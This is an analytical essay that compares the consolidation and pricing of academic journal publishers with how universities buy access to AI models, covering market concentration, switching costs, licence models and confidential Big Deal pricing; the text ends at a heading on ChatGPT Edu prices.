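# What academic publishing consolidation predicts about institutional dependence on AI providers

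## How a few publishers came to dominate journals, and how universities now buy AI

Academic publishing consolidated as a small number of companies came to own a large share of the world's most-read scholarly journals. This consolidation began before the internet and sped up in the 1990s, and it left university libraries paying for material they could not easily do without or buy elsewhere. Universities, hospitals and ministries now also buy access to artificial intelligence (AI) models from a small number of AI providers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that sell access to models they run. The AI market is only a few years old, but the journal market has decades of recorded prices, mergers and disputes that AI buyers may be able to learn from.

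### Who does the work and who pays

A researcher, often on a public salary, writes an article and sends it to a journal. An editor, usually another academic, asks two or more specialists, who are normally unpaid, to judge it (peer review). If the journal accepts the article, the author commonly signs the copyright over to the publisher, which edits, formats and distributes the text. The author's own university library then pays to read it.

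Puehringer, Rath and Griesebner (2021), in *The political economy of academic publishing*, identified four ways public money benefits publishers: subscriptions, publishing fees, the free work of reviewers and editors, and the articles themselves. For the social sciences in Austria, a field of about 1,500 researchers with doctorates, they put the total at between €66.55 million and €103.2 million a year, about a quarter of all public funding for the field. Publishers did not receive all of this in cash, because the total includes the value of working hours. Universities in the Netherlands pay commercial publishers an estimated €50 to 60 million a year in cash, according to van der Kolk (2026) in *How Publishers Extract Money, Labor, and Data from Universities*.

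Academics put up with the arrangement because their careers depend on it. Appointment committees and funders look at where a candidate has published, and they give great weight to well-known journals. *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon, 2015) describes two other unusual features of the market. Higher prices do not reduce demand, because the people who read journals do not pay for them; libraries supply 68 to 75% of journal revenue. Authors may also submit a manuscript to only one journal at a time, a convention that goes back to a medical journal's 1969 rule, so each journal is the only source of the articles it prints.

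Publishers do provide services in return. Elsevier, the largest, belongs to the London-listed group RELX. In an investor presentation, RELX (2026) reported that Elsevier's journals received more than 4.6 million submissions in the year to June 2026 and published some 800,000 articles, drawing on over 37,000 editors and 1.9 million reviewers. Gunther Eysenbach, commenting on van der Kolk's article, listed other tasks that critics tend to forget, including indexing, preservation and handling retractions. The dispute is over what this work should cost. Larivière and colleagues compared publication fees as high as $5,000 with estimates that preparing a paper costs 20 to 40 US dollars a page. The gap is wide, although the estimates date from around 2000.

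### The serials crisis

Librarians call journals "serials", and they use "the serials crisis" to mean a long period in which journal prices rose faster than inflation and library budgets. They were already worried about the cost of materials in the 1970s. The worry faded around 1980, when they turned their attention to automation, and returned after some publishers began charging customers abroad far more than distribution costs could explain. *Libraries Stunned by Journal Price Increases*, a news report from the 1980s, put the rise in journal prices at 14 to 18% in a single year, attributed much of it to the fall of the dollar, and said American research libraries faced large cancellations.

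The longest series of figures comes from the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), whose members are large North American research libraries. *One More Revolution to Make*, an essay in favour of free scientific publishing, cites ARL's figures for the worst years. Between 1986 and 1997, the unit cost of a journal rose 169%, or about 9.4% a year, while consumer prices rose 46%, or about 3.5% a year.

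ARL's chart for 1986 to 2005 shows unit cost rising 167%, slightly less than the essay gives for a period eight years shorter. ARL's members reported that some publishers had begun to offer electronic titles for a surcharge of 10 or 20% on the base subscription. Libraries counted these titles as subscriptions, which lowered the average cost, so the smaller increase doesn't show that publishers had stopped raising prices. ARL later changed how it counted and dropped unit cost from the chart. Total spending is harder to distort, and it kept climbing. *Research Library Trends* (ARL, 2012) reports that spending on serials rose 402% between 1986 and 2011, against 71% for books. Part of that increase bought more journals, so it overstates the rise in price, but it does show that spending shifted toward serials. In 2005 the member libraries bought 7% fewer books than in 1986.

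### Mergers, and the move from owning to renting

Before the Second World War, scholarly societies published most journals. Commercial publishers then grew by founding journals and buying existing ones. Elsevier's parent bought Pergamon Press, a large British science publisher, in 1991. Larivière and colleagues found that journals seldom moved from small publishers to big ones before 1997, and then moved in waves. In 1997 and 1998, Taylor & Francis took over journals from Gordon & Breach, Routledge and others. Elsevier added Academic Press and several medical houses in 2001, and Springer absorbed Kluwer in 2004. Wiley-Blackwell bought more steadily, averaging 39 journals a year from 2001 to 2004.

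Many of the sellers were small societies that lacked the means to go online by themselves. Large societies, such as those in physics and chemistry, managed the move and kept their journals. The journals that were sold gained little influence under their new owners. Larivière and colleagues tracked citation rates for ten years before and after a change of publisher, and found a slight improvement in the natural and medical sciences and none in the social sciences and humanities.

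The move online also changed what libraries were paying for. A library that cancelled a printed journal kept the old volumes. With an online journal, the library pays for access to the publisher's website, and when it stops paying it can lose the back issues too, unless the contract provides otherwise. The shift from print took about twenty years. Print brought in 64% of RELX's revenue in 2000 and 4% in 2024, though these shares cover the whole group, including its legal and business information. Serving one more online subscriber costs the publisher almost nothing, so cost sets almost no minimum price, and what a library pays depends on how badly it needs the journals and how much money it has.

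These conditions produced the Big Deal, a contract that libraries still argue about. It covers all or most of a publisher's journals at one price, which is lower than the sum of their individual prices. Libraries often sign one through a consortium, a group of institutions that negotiates one contract for its members. Sweden's consortium, Bibsam, dates from 1996 and has 85 members. Open access articles are free for anyone to read online. The author, or someone on the author's behalf, often pays to make an article open access through a fee called an article processing charge (APC).

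Since then, the large publishers have been buying tools that researchers and universities use alongside journals. Winter and Sardino, writing for a Canadian observatory of open scholarship, listed Elsevier's purchases of the reference manager Mendeley in 2013, the preprint repository SSRN in 2016, the repository company bepress in 2017, and Interfolio, whose software universities use for hiring and promotion, in 2022. Wiley bought the open-access publisher Hindawi in 2021.

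### How much the largest publishers control

Larivière and colleagues were the first to measure this concentration over several decades. They used 44.5 million documents published between 1973 and 2013 and indexed in the Web of Science, a commercial database of the most-cited journals. The database lists a publisher for every issue but is slow to reflect takeovers. For example, it listed Pergamon as a separate publisher until 2000. The researchers therefore reconstructed the history of mergers from company records and press releases, and credited a journal to a parent company from the year that company held at least 51% of the publisher. They then identified the five publishers with the most papers in 2013 and measured their share in earlier years.

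In the natural and medical sciences, the five largest publishers had a little over 20% of papers in 1973, 30% in 1996, 50% in 2006 and 53% in 2013. In the social sciences and humanities, they had less than 10% until 1990, about 15% in the mid-1990s and 51% in 2013. Elsevier, Springer, Wiley-Blackwell and Taylor & Francis are among the top five in both areas. The fifth is Sage in the social sciences and humanities, and the American Chemical Society in the natural and medical sciences. The latter is a scholarly society, so not all of the top five are commercial publishers. The share also varied widely by discipline, rising from 17% in 1995 to 71% in 2013 in psychology but reaching only 20% in the humanities.

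The study starts from the five largest publishers of 2013 and traces them back, so its figure for 1973 is the share those same companies held then. The five largest publishers of 1973 may well have held more. The share rose sharply from the mid-1990s, when journals were moving online, and the study's explanation is that digital publishing favoured large firms. But the merger waves came at the same time, and counts of ownership cannot separate the two causes.

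The choice of database matters even more. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière, 2024) compares the Web of Science with Dimensions and OpenAlex, which include almost any journal with standard identifiers and hold nearly twice as many articles. In the Web of Science, the five largest publishers had 59% of articles in 2021. In Dimensions they had 37%, down from 54% in 1997, and in OpenAlex 38%, down from 55%. The difference comes from thousands of small journals. Many of them use Open Journal Systems, a free program released in 2002, and the Web of Science covers 1% of the journals that use it.

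Both results are sound, and they measure different things. Over the past quarter-century, publishing as a whole has become less concentrated, while the journals that count towards a career, which researchers press their libraries to buy, have become more concentrated. The five largest publishers' share also varies by country. Researchers in Indonesia placed 14% of their articles in the natural and medical sciences with these publishers, and 5% of those in the social sciences; in western Europe, North America and China the share is generally well above half. These shares measure where researchers publish, and those in a country with a low share may still need to read what the large publishers own.

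### What the publishers earn

The profits have lasted. The operating margin of Elsevier's division (operating profit as a share of revenue) never fell below 30% between 1991 and 2013, when it was 38.9%. RELX's *Key financial data* puts the division's adjusted profit for 2025 at £1,035 million on revenue of £2,714 million, or 38%. Springer Nature's *Very strong business performance delivered in 2025* (2026) reports a profit of €486.4 million on revenue of €1,517.2 million for its research division, and a contract renewal rate of nearly 100%. *Infrastructure Landlords* (2026), an anonymous essay on the website of the Open Library of Humanities (OLH), a non-profit publisher, gives the figures for Taylor & Francis. PLOS's *Financial overview 2025* reports a surplus of $3.6 million for the year at that larger non-profit, which is funded mainly by publication fees.

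| Publisher, 2025 | Revenue | Adjusted profit or surplus | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELX, science and medical division (Elsevier) | £2,714m | £1,035m | 38% |
| Taylor & Francis | £671m | £246m | 37% |
| Springer Nature, research division | €1,517m | €486m | 32% |
| PLOS (non-profit) | $49m | $3.6m | 7% |

Without returns on its investments, PLOS's surplus would have been about 3%. The comparison is imperfect because PLOS is much smaller than the others, and the commercial divisions sell databases and software as well as journals. "Adjusted" profit also leaves out some costs of past acquisitions. RELX (2026) reports an adjusted margin of 35.5% for the whole group in the first half of 2026; the margin on its unadjusted profit is about 32.5%. These differences do not fully explain a gap of 25 percentage points or more. Open access has not eliminated the gap either. More than half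 of the research articles Springer Nature published in 2025 were free to read, and Elsevier's margin is about the same as in 2013.

### How institutions buy AI in late 2026

Universities mostly pay AI providers for the use of large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs on computers they own or rent, and customers use them over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run the model on suitable hardware.

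AI providers rely on cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The main ones are Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a literature review from the University of Gdańsk, Marciniak (2026) described a self-reinforcing cycle in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. He also warned that a choice among several models can be narrower than it looks, since all of them may run on the same company's cloud or chips. His review does not measure how often this happens.

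An institution can pay for AI in several ways, and a large university may use all of them at once.

The simplest way for a university to buy AI is the seat licence, a fixed price per user, usually for a month or a year. Staff and students get a chat assistant under the university's own login, and the finance office knows the bill in advance. The university pays the same for a lecturer who never opens the program as for one who uses it all day, much as its library pays for journals that nobody reads.

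Usage credits are prepaid units that users spend on costlier models or features. Providers sell them alongside seats or instead of seats. When software calls a model directly, for example to sort thousands of documents, providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The bill then grows with use, and a research group with an ambitious project can spend in a week what its department had budgeted for a term.

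A third way for universities to buy AI is through a cloud company. The university already has a contract for storage and computing, and it adds a model from the cloud company's catalogue to the same account. This saves a procurement procedure, but the university's contract may be with a firm that did not make the model. Cloud companies also give universities free credits. According to Marciniak, these give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but researchers may drift towards projects that suit the donor's platform.

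Lastly, institutions get AI through software they already have. Suppliers of office software build models into word processors, email and spreadsheets, sometimes as a paid extra and sometimes as part of a new price for the whole package. When AI is included in the package price, the institution may never decide separately whether to buy it.

Publishers are now part of this market too. RELX's legal business runs 17 language models in its products, and the company's presentation lists cloud companies and language models among the outside technology its risk business buys. Van der Kolk noted that Microsoft paid Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, about $10 million for access to AI training data. A library that renews a database contract may therefore be buying AI from a publisher that buys it from a provider.

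Some of what happened to journals came from the habits of scholarship, in which authors write without pay and committees judge them by the journals they publish in. Other causes are familiar to software buyers, such as high fixed costs, copies that cost almost nothing to make, and access that ends when payments stop. Which results of the journal market should AI buyers expect to see again?

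## Checking whether journals and AI models are alike enough to compare

Publishers could raise prices for decades because several conditions held at once. A library could not use one journal in place of another. Serving one more online reader cost the publisher almost nothing. Researchers chose the journals, but libraries paid for them. A library that stopped paying could lose access to what it had already bought. A new journal needed years to build a reputation that helped researchers' careers. AI buyers should expect similar results only where similar conditions hold.

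Substitutability, or how easily a buyer can use one product instead of another, matters most. A buyer gains little from having many sellers if their products can't replace one another.

### No article replaces another

A doctor who wants the results of a particular drug trial needs the article that reports them, and a cheaper publisher's article about a different trial is no help. If Elsevier raises its prices, a library cannot get the same articles from Wiley, and it probably wants Wiley's journals as well. Journals compete for shares of a fixed budget, but as prices rose, libraries covered part of the increase by buying fewer books. Authors have more choice than readers because they can send a manuscript elsewhere if a journal charges too much, although a hiring committee may not value the two journals equally.

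Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred firms with 1% each scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Before that, the threshold was 2,500.

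Suppose five publishers each have 10% of all articles and 500 small ones each have 0.1%. The five large publishers contribute 5 × 100 = 500 points and the small ones 500 × 0.01 = 5, for a total of 505. By the American limits, this is a competitive market. The real figures are not much higher. The five largest publishers have 59% of articles in the Web of Science, which would give about 700 points if split evenly and more if split unevenly.

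Yet journal prices rose much faster than inflation. The HHI is informative only if the products in a market can replace one another, and articles cannot. A library that needs a particular article has only one seller, so the HHI for that purchase is 10,000 however many publishers exist. A falling HHI would not have helped libraries either. Publishing as a whole has become less concentrated since the late 1990s, but Elsevier's profit margin has stayed high.

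### What concentration figures show for AI

The HHI is more useful for AI, because two models that can both summarise a report do compete for the same work. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) put the index for the sale of access to language models at 4,558 in early 2023, 3,215 a year later and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the three years, while DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. On those shares, OpenAI's contribution to the index fell from 4,225 points to 1,156, which is more than the index itself fell.

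Du concluded that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to hurry, but the evidence for this is thin. He had no data on sales volume, so he estimated market shares indirectly. He also used the old limit of 2,500 to call the 2026 market moderately concentrated. By the newer limit of 1,800, it is still highly concentrated, and its four largest firms had 81% of the market.

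Business spending doesn't show the same fall. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites industry estimates in which OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models dropped from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The squares of these three shares add up to 2,693 for 2023 and 2,770 for 2025. Smaller suppliers would add more to the 2023 total, since they had 31% of spending then and 12% in 2025, so concentration may have fallen somewhat, but it did not halve. The lead also passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, a change the HHI does not measure.

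A university has more choice when buying AI than when buying journals, but judging by the HHI alone would lead to the opposite conclusion, because even Du's lowest figure is about four times the 505 in the five-publisher example.

### Whether buyers switch between models

The best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models through a single connection. A customer switches models by editing one line of code and pays the developer's list price plus a small fee. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, so researchers can follow customers' choices week by week.

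Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability when it appeared. Measured from its fourth week on sale, the typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four fifths of what it lost.

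A model version can lose market share without losing customers. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the version's dollar revenue hardly changed, and much of its lost share was new work going to newer models. To see whether customers were also replacing old versions, Zhang and colleagues looked at 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter. Old versions lost share within those applications nearly as fast as on the whole marketplace.

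The speed depended on the task. In programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. Halving took 25 weeks in academic work and 38 in health, and the share did not fall in translation. A university that uses AI mainly for reading and writing would therefore probably see slower turnover than the headline figure suggests.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found similar churn among companies. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed ten months earlier. But they found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models. Switching between one provider's models puts little pressure on that provider's prices.

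The balance between closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and open-weight models has swung widely. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and cost about six times as much as open ones. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their study, optimally shifting work to open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Customers may have passed up this saving because the usual tests miss real differences in quality. Demirer and colleagues suggested that customers may also worry about an open model's reputation, privacy and support.

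According to Demirer and colleagues, the share of open-weight models rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the share at about a third in late 2025 and thought the market had settled at roughly 30%, but it changed again in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January and 23% in July.

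Weekly use of those four companies' closed models still rose from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens in the same six months, but the rest of the marketplace grew much faster. Token counts also exaggerate the shift in spending. If open models still cost a sixth as much as closed ones and handled all the remaining traffic, the four companies would have kept nearly two thirds of the money.

Price seems to explain little of this movement. Three studies estimated how use responds to a price that is 10% lower, and each compared different things:

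| Study | What it compared | Extra use when the price is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, without adjusting for quality | 0.5 to 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of similar capability | About 7% |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model from different hosts | A little over 10% |

The response grows as the products become more alike but is modest even for identical models. Capability has a far larger effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. Lisk (2026), a student study at New York University's business school, found that customers also tend to stay with either closed or open models. When a model's price rises by 10%, use of a similar model in the same group rises by about 1.3%, and use of one in the other group rises by less than 0.1%. List prices seldom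 change, so Lisk had little price variation to work with. Estimates of this kind also cannot capture what happens when a much better open model appears.

Competition between AI providers therefore benefits customers mostly through new models, which offer more for the money. It has much less effect on the prices of models already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that these prices rarely change, and that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after customers had adopted them.

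### Why a university moves more slowly

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Its customers are mostly software developers, many of whom use it because they want to be able to switch models. Large organisations with negotiated contracts are absent from the data.

Evidence on ordinary businesses shows much less movement. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures showing that 11% of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Market shares can change quickly even when few customers leave, because companies more often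 add a second provider than drop the first.

A switching cost is what a buyer loses in money, time and quality by changing supplier. Even on OpenRouter, customers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment to a new set of models, because they must first test a model on their own work. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a heavy user recovers the cost of testing within weeks, but a light user may never recover it. A university has thousands of light users. It may also have a year left on its seat licences, a security review to repeat and teaching materials that describe one company's assistant.

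A large enough saving can still justify the trouble of switching models. Taboga gave the example of Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The OpenRouter studies show that one model can technically do another's work, which was never true of journal articles. The switching speed they record is probably an upper limit for a university.

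### The other four features

**Cost of serving one more user.** Unlike a publisher admitting another reader, an AI provider needs chips and electricity for every answer, so each answer costs it money and it can run out of capacity. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, temporarily had to stop taking new subscriptions in July 2026 after releasing its Kimi K3 model.

**Who chooses and who pays.** Journal readers do not see what subscriptions cost, but whether AI users see the cost depends on how their university buys it. *Wrong Way Round*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Horst Eidenmueller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, describes two arrangements. Oxford gives all students and staff free access to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities. The University of Pennsylvania offers it at $13 per user per month, paid by a school or department that needs it for a course or research. Oxford's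 arrangement separates users from the bill, as journal subscriptions do. Pennsylvania's brings the decision closer to whoever pays, and a research group that pays for its own tokens has good reason to compare prices. Career pressure also ties researchers to certain journals but not to AI providers, since committees do not promote people for using a particular company's model.

When a contract ends, the university keeps the text, code and analyses that its staff made with the model, but loses access to the model. The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it while the university is still paying. Zhang and colleagues examined 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral and found that developers withdrew them after a median of 16 months. A researcher who needs a withdrawn version to repeat an analysis cannot buy a substitute. Cancelling a journal is less final, because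 its articles still exist and another library may hold them. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the university can store the model file and run it later on suitable hardware.

**Ease of entry.** Anyone can start a journal cheaply with free software, but building its reputation may take decades. The main obstacle in AI is money, because training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a good one can attract customers within weeks. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers released open-weight models, while the number of companies making closed ones hardly changed. The number of firms that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90, because anyone with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model.

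| Feature | Journals | AI models | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | No article replaces another | Several models can do most tasks, but changing takes work | No |
| Cost of one more user | Almost nothing | Computing power for every answer | No |
| Who chooses, who pays | Researchers choose, libraries pay | Separate under a campus-wide licence, often the same when a research group pays by the token | Partly |
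| What the buyer keeps | Print volumes; online, only what the contract grants | The output, and the model only if it is open-weight | Mostly |
| Ease of entry | Cheap to start, slow to gain a reputation | Costly at the frontier, quick to gain customers | No |

### Should AI providers pay universities?

Universities give publishers their articles and then pay to read them. Eidenmueller argued that universities are making a similar mistake with AI. In his view, a famous university helps an AI provider in three ways: its name reassures other buyers, its staff and students try the product in every discipline, and it takes much of the blame if something goes wrong. He concluded that companies such as OpenAI should offer leading universities deep discounts and in many cases pay them.

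Eidenmueller estimates that some 31,700 of Oxford's roughly 43,000 students and staff might become active users. If each saves time worth $120 to $240 a year, Oxford gains $4 million to $8 million a year. Oxford's example might also help OpenAI win dozens of other university contracts, worth tens of millions of dollars in profit over several years. Eidenmueller thought that even the share of this profit due to Oxford would probably exceed Oxford's own benefit from the licence in a year. He would split the total benefit equally because neither side can make the deal without the other.

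The calculation compares OpenAI's gain over several years with Oxford's benefit in one year. Over five years, Oxford's benefit on the same figures would be $20 million to $40 million, about as much as OpenAI's whole gain from the extra contracts, and Oxford is responsible for only part of that gain. The estimated benefit per user is probably too low as well. Eidenmueller checked it against what individuals pay for a subscription, but a lecturer whose time costs $50 an hour would gain $250 by saving five hours in a year. He offered the figure for OpenAI as a rough guess, and no sales data support it.

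The parallel with publishing is also weaker than it looks, because a publisher has nothing to sell without articles, whereas an AI provider that loses one university still has its model and its other customers. If Oxford refuses, the provider can approach Yale. Eidenmueller's advice to threaten a public exit could work for a handful of famous universities, especially before their rivals have signed, but not for a little-known college.

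Publishing also gives reason to doubt that people who contribute value get paid for it. Academics have written and reviewed articles for generations without payment from publishers, because each of them needed the journal more than it needed them. When Microsoft paid for access to AI training data, it paid the publisher, Informa. Eidenmueller's case is strongest for things a university can withhold. For example, it can refuse to appear in a provider's advertising or take part in product trials unless it gets a lower price. As he noted, universities can also buy from a rival provider or run an open-weight model, and even little-known ones have those options.

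### Whether cloud computing is a better comparison

Cloud companies usually charge by use, and their services resemble AI in several ways that journals do not. One company's storage can replace another's, each extra customer takes up physical equipment, and entering the market requires a great deal of capital. Cloud companies are also part of the AI market. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to assemble a network of suppliers, in which cloud companies are between chip makers and model developers.

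The cloud comparison suggests that a university would become dependent on an AI provider over time. A library depends on a journal from the first day because only one publisher has the articles. A cloud customer has a choice at first, but gradually loses it as its staff write software for one company's services and store more data there. If AI follows the cloud pattern, a university will be freest to leave in its first year. How easily it can leave later will depend largely on how its staff build their tools, whereas libraries never had that kind of control over their dependence on journals.

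AI bills should also follow a different pattern from journal bills. Journal prices rose for much the same service, whereas a cloud bill can grow at constant prices because the customer uses more. The OpenRouter data look more like the cloud pattern, because list prices rarely change and use grows very quickly. But the data cover only customers who pay by the token. A campus-wide seat licence with a fixed annual fee is closer to a journal subscription, and the OpenRouter studies don't cover how its price changes at renewal.

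Free alternatives may also affect AI differently from publishing. New open-access journals did not replace the old ones, because readers still needed the articles in both. Software is a more encouraging precedent. Taboga described how free programs spread in the 1990s without ending the software industry's profits. Companies instead earned money from support, hosting and other services around the free product, and Amazon built a business on running free database programs for customers. Open-weight models could likewise lower what a university pays for a model but leave it dependent on the company that runs the model.

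That would still be an improvement on a closed model, because hosts of open-weight models compete on price. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 firms selling access to some of the same open-weight models, at widely different prices. A closed model costs nearly the same wherever a customer buys it, since its developer decides who may sell it and usually on what terms. A university may be able to buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but that choice is unlikely to lower the price.

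## Reading a price offer

AI providers publish list prices for their models, but a university that wants access for all its students and staff usually negotiates its own price. Libraries have bought journals that way for decades. The buyer knows what it paid last year and what the seller is asking now, but to judge the offer it also needs to know what similar institutions pay for the same thing. In publishing, economists had to use public-records laws to find out what institutions were paying.

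### What libraries paid for the same journals

Large commercial publishers insisted on confidentiality clauses that barred libraries from telling anyone what they paid for a Big Deal. But most American states have open-records laws that require public institutions to disclose their financial dealings. Bergstrom, Courant and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating big deal journal bundles*, used these laws to request contracts from public universities across the country. According to Library Journal's *Study: Journal Bundle Discounts Vary Widely Across Institutions*, they obtained more than 360 contracts from 55 university libraries and a dozen consortia. The contracts were with six commercial publishers and three non-profit ones.

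Elsevier opposed two of the requests. It sued Washington State University, arguing that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help its rivals, and it contested a request in Texas. State authorities rejected both challenges, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019*.

Under the contracts, universities of similar size paid very different prices. The table gives 2009 prices for Elsevier's main package, the Freedom Collection, which covered about 2,200 journals.

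| University | Students | Doctorates a year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 28,333 | 285 | $1,725,023 |
| Tennessee | 27,635 | 230 | $579,815 |
| Michigan | 39,447 | 787 | $2,164,830 |
| Wisconsin | 35,295 | 696 | $1,215,516 |
| Alabama A&M | 5,742 | 14 | $253,057 |
| Alabama in Huntsville | 5,754 | 32 | $55,609 |

Colorado paid three times as much as Tennessee. Alabama A&M paid four and a half times as much as the university in Huntsville, although A&M had the same number of students and awarded fewer than half as many doctorates.

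Bergstrom and colleagues also estimated how prices varied with a university's size and type. For a large research university, their formula for Elsevier starts at about $599,000, adds $2,290 for each doctorate awarded in a year and subtracts $1.50 for each student. (It also has terms for medical schools and hospitals, but their effect on Elsevier's price was too uncertain to be useful.) The formula predicts about $1.08 million for Tennessee and $1.21 million for Colorado. Tennessee paid little more than half the predicted price, while Colorado paid over 40% more than predicted. A library with such a formula would at least know when to ask the publisher to explain its price.

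The economists compared publishers by dividing the price of each package by the number of citations its journals received. A price per article would have given articles in uncited journals as much weight as articles in famous ones.

| Cost per citation | Large research universities | Smaller research universities | Colleges with few or no doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit publishers | $1.01 | $0.93 | $0.70 |
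| Elsevier | $2.25 | $0.71 | $0.14 |
| Springer | $2.90 | $1.41 | $0.45 |
| Wiley | $5.19 | $1.48 | $0.48 |
| Sage | $7.24 | $3.90 | $1.69 |

At large research universities, Elsevier cost a little over twice as much per citation as the non-profit publishers. If a library dropped the worst-value non-profit packages but kept 90% of the citations, the non-profit price would fall to $0.69 per citation, and Elsevier would cost more than three times as much. Elsevier was still the best value among the commercial publishers, though its total bill was by far the largest. Taylor & Francis charged these universities $10.80 per citation.

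Elsevier charged the small colleges a fifth of the non-profit price per citation, but that may not have been a bargain, because the citations come from researchers everywhere and a teaching college may use very little of a research package. A price per person covered has the same weakness in an AI offer, because many of those people may never log in.

### How publishers set a different price for each library

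Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same product when the cost of serving them does not explain the difference. To do this, a seller needs some freedom from competition, some idea of what each buyer would pay, and a way to stop customers who pay little from reselling to those who pay more. Journal publishers met all three conditions. No other company sold the same articles, and a licence covered only the library's own users.

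In the early days of online journals, a library's past spending on print was the best clue to what it would pay. *Secrets of the big deal journal pricing* (Bergstrom, 2014) describes the usual offer, in which the publisher added up the library's spending on its print subscriptions and proposed a five-year contract that started 10 to 15% above that total and rose by 7% a year. In return, the library kept its paper journals and got online access to everything else on the publisher's list. A library that did not bargain hard could then expect new five-year contracts with increases of about 5% a year.

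On those terms, a library that had spent $1 million on print would pay $1.10 million to $1.15 million in the first year, $1.44 million to $1.51 million in the fifth, and $1.84 million to $1.92 million in the tenth. A library of the same size that had spent half as much on print would pay half as much each year. Differences in what libraries spent on print in the late 1990s therefore affected what they paid long after the paper journals had stopped mattering.

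Sage defended its prices to Library Journal, saying it had tried to be consistent in how much extra it charged universities for journals they had not bought before. It also said its price tiers reflected enrolment and research activity. But two similar libraries that pay a consistent surcharge will still have different bills if their earlier spending differed.

Price discrimination helped some buyers. Elsevier's average price was about $1.2 million for a large research university and about $73,000 for a college that awarded mainly master's degrees. Most such colleges could not have bought the package at a single price, since their journal budgets averaged $524,000. Non-profit publishers also charged small institutions less, but the gap was much narrower. The American Physical Society's package, for example, cost $18,310 at the top tier and $10,905 for a master's college.

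Secrecy helps a seller maintain these differences. If Colorado's librarians had known Tennessee's price, they could have asked for it. Bergstrom suspected that publishers hid their prices partly for this reason, and partly to stop academics from seeing how much more they charged than non-profit publishers.

However, a seller may grant a discount more readily if it can keep the discount secret. If every library could have seen Tennessee's price and demanded the same, Elsevier might have refused to offer it to Tennessee. A university with an unusually good deal therefore has its own reason to keep the price secret. If prices had been public, they would probably have varied less, with some libraries paying more.

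Some deals also fail because sellers have to guess what buyers will pay. Between 2006 and 2012, the share of North American research libraries with a full Big Deal fell from 25% to 20% for Elsevier and from 29% to 16% for Wiley. About 60% had one with the non-profit American Chemical Society. Bergstrom argued that the publishers had lost sales they could have made at lower prices, while readers lost access to journals that would have cost almost nothing to supply.

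Researchers elsewhere have had mixed success in uncovering prices. Lawson and Meghreblian (2015), in *Journal subscription expenditure of UK higher education institutions*, sent 589 requests under Britain's freedom of information law, which overrides non-disclosure clauses. They gathered figures for 153 institutions and over £430 million of spending. To avoid refusals, they didn't ask exactly which journals each payment covered, and warned that two universities might be paying for different packages. In Austria, Puehringer and colleagues asked the national library consortium several times for its subscription costs but never got them.

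### What three university systems pay for ChatGPT

The prices below come from three American public university systems that bought ChatGPT Edu and either announced their terms or confirmed them to reporters.

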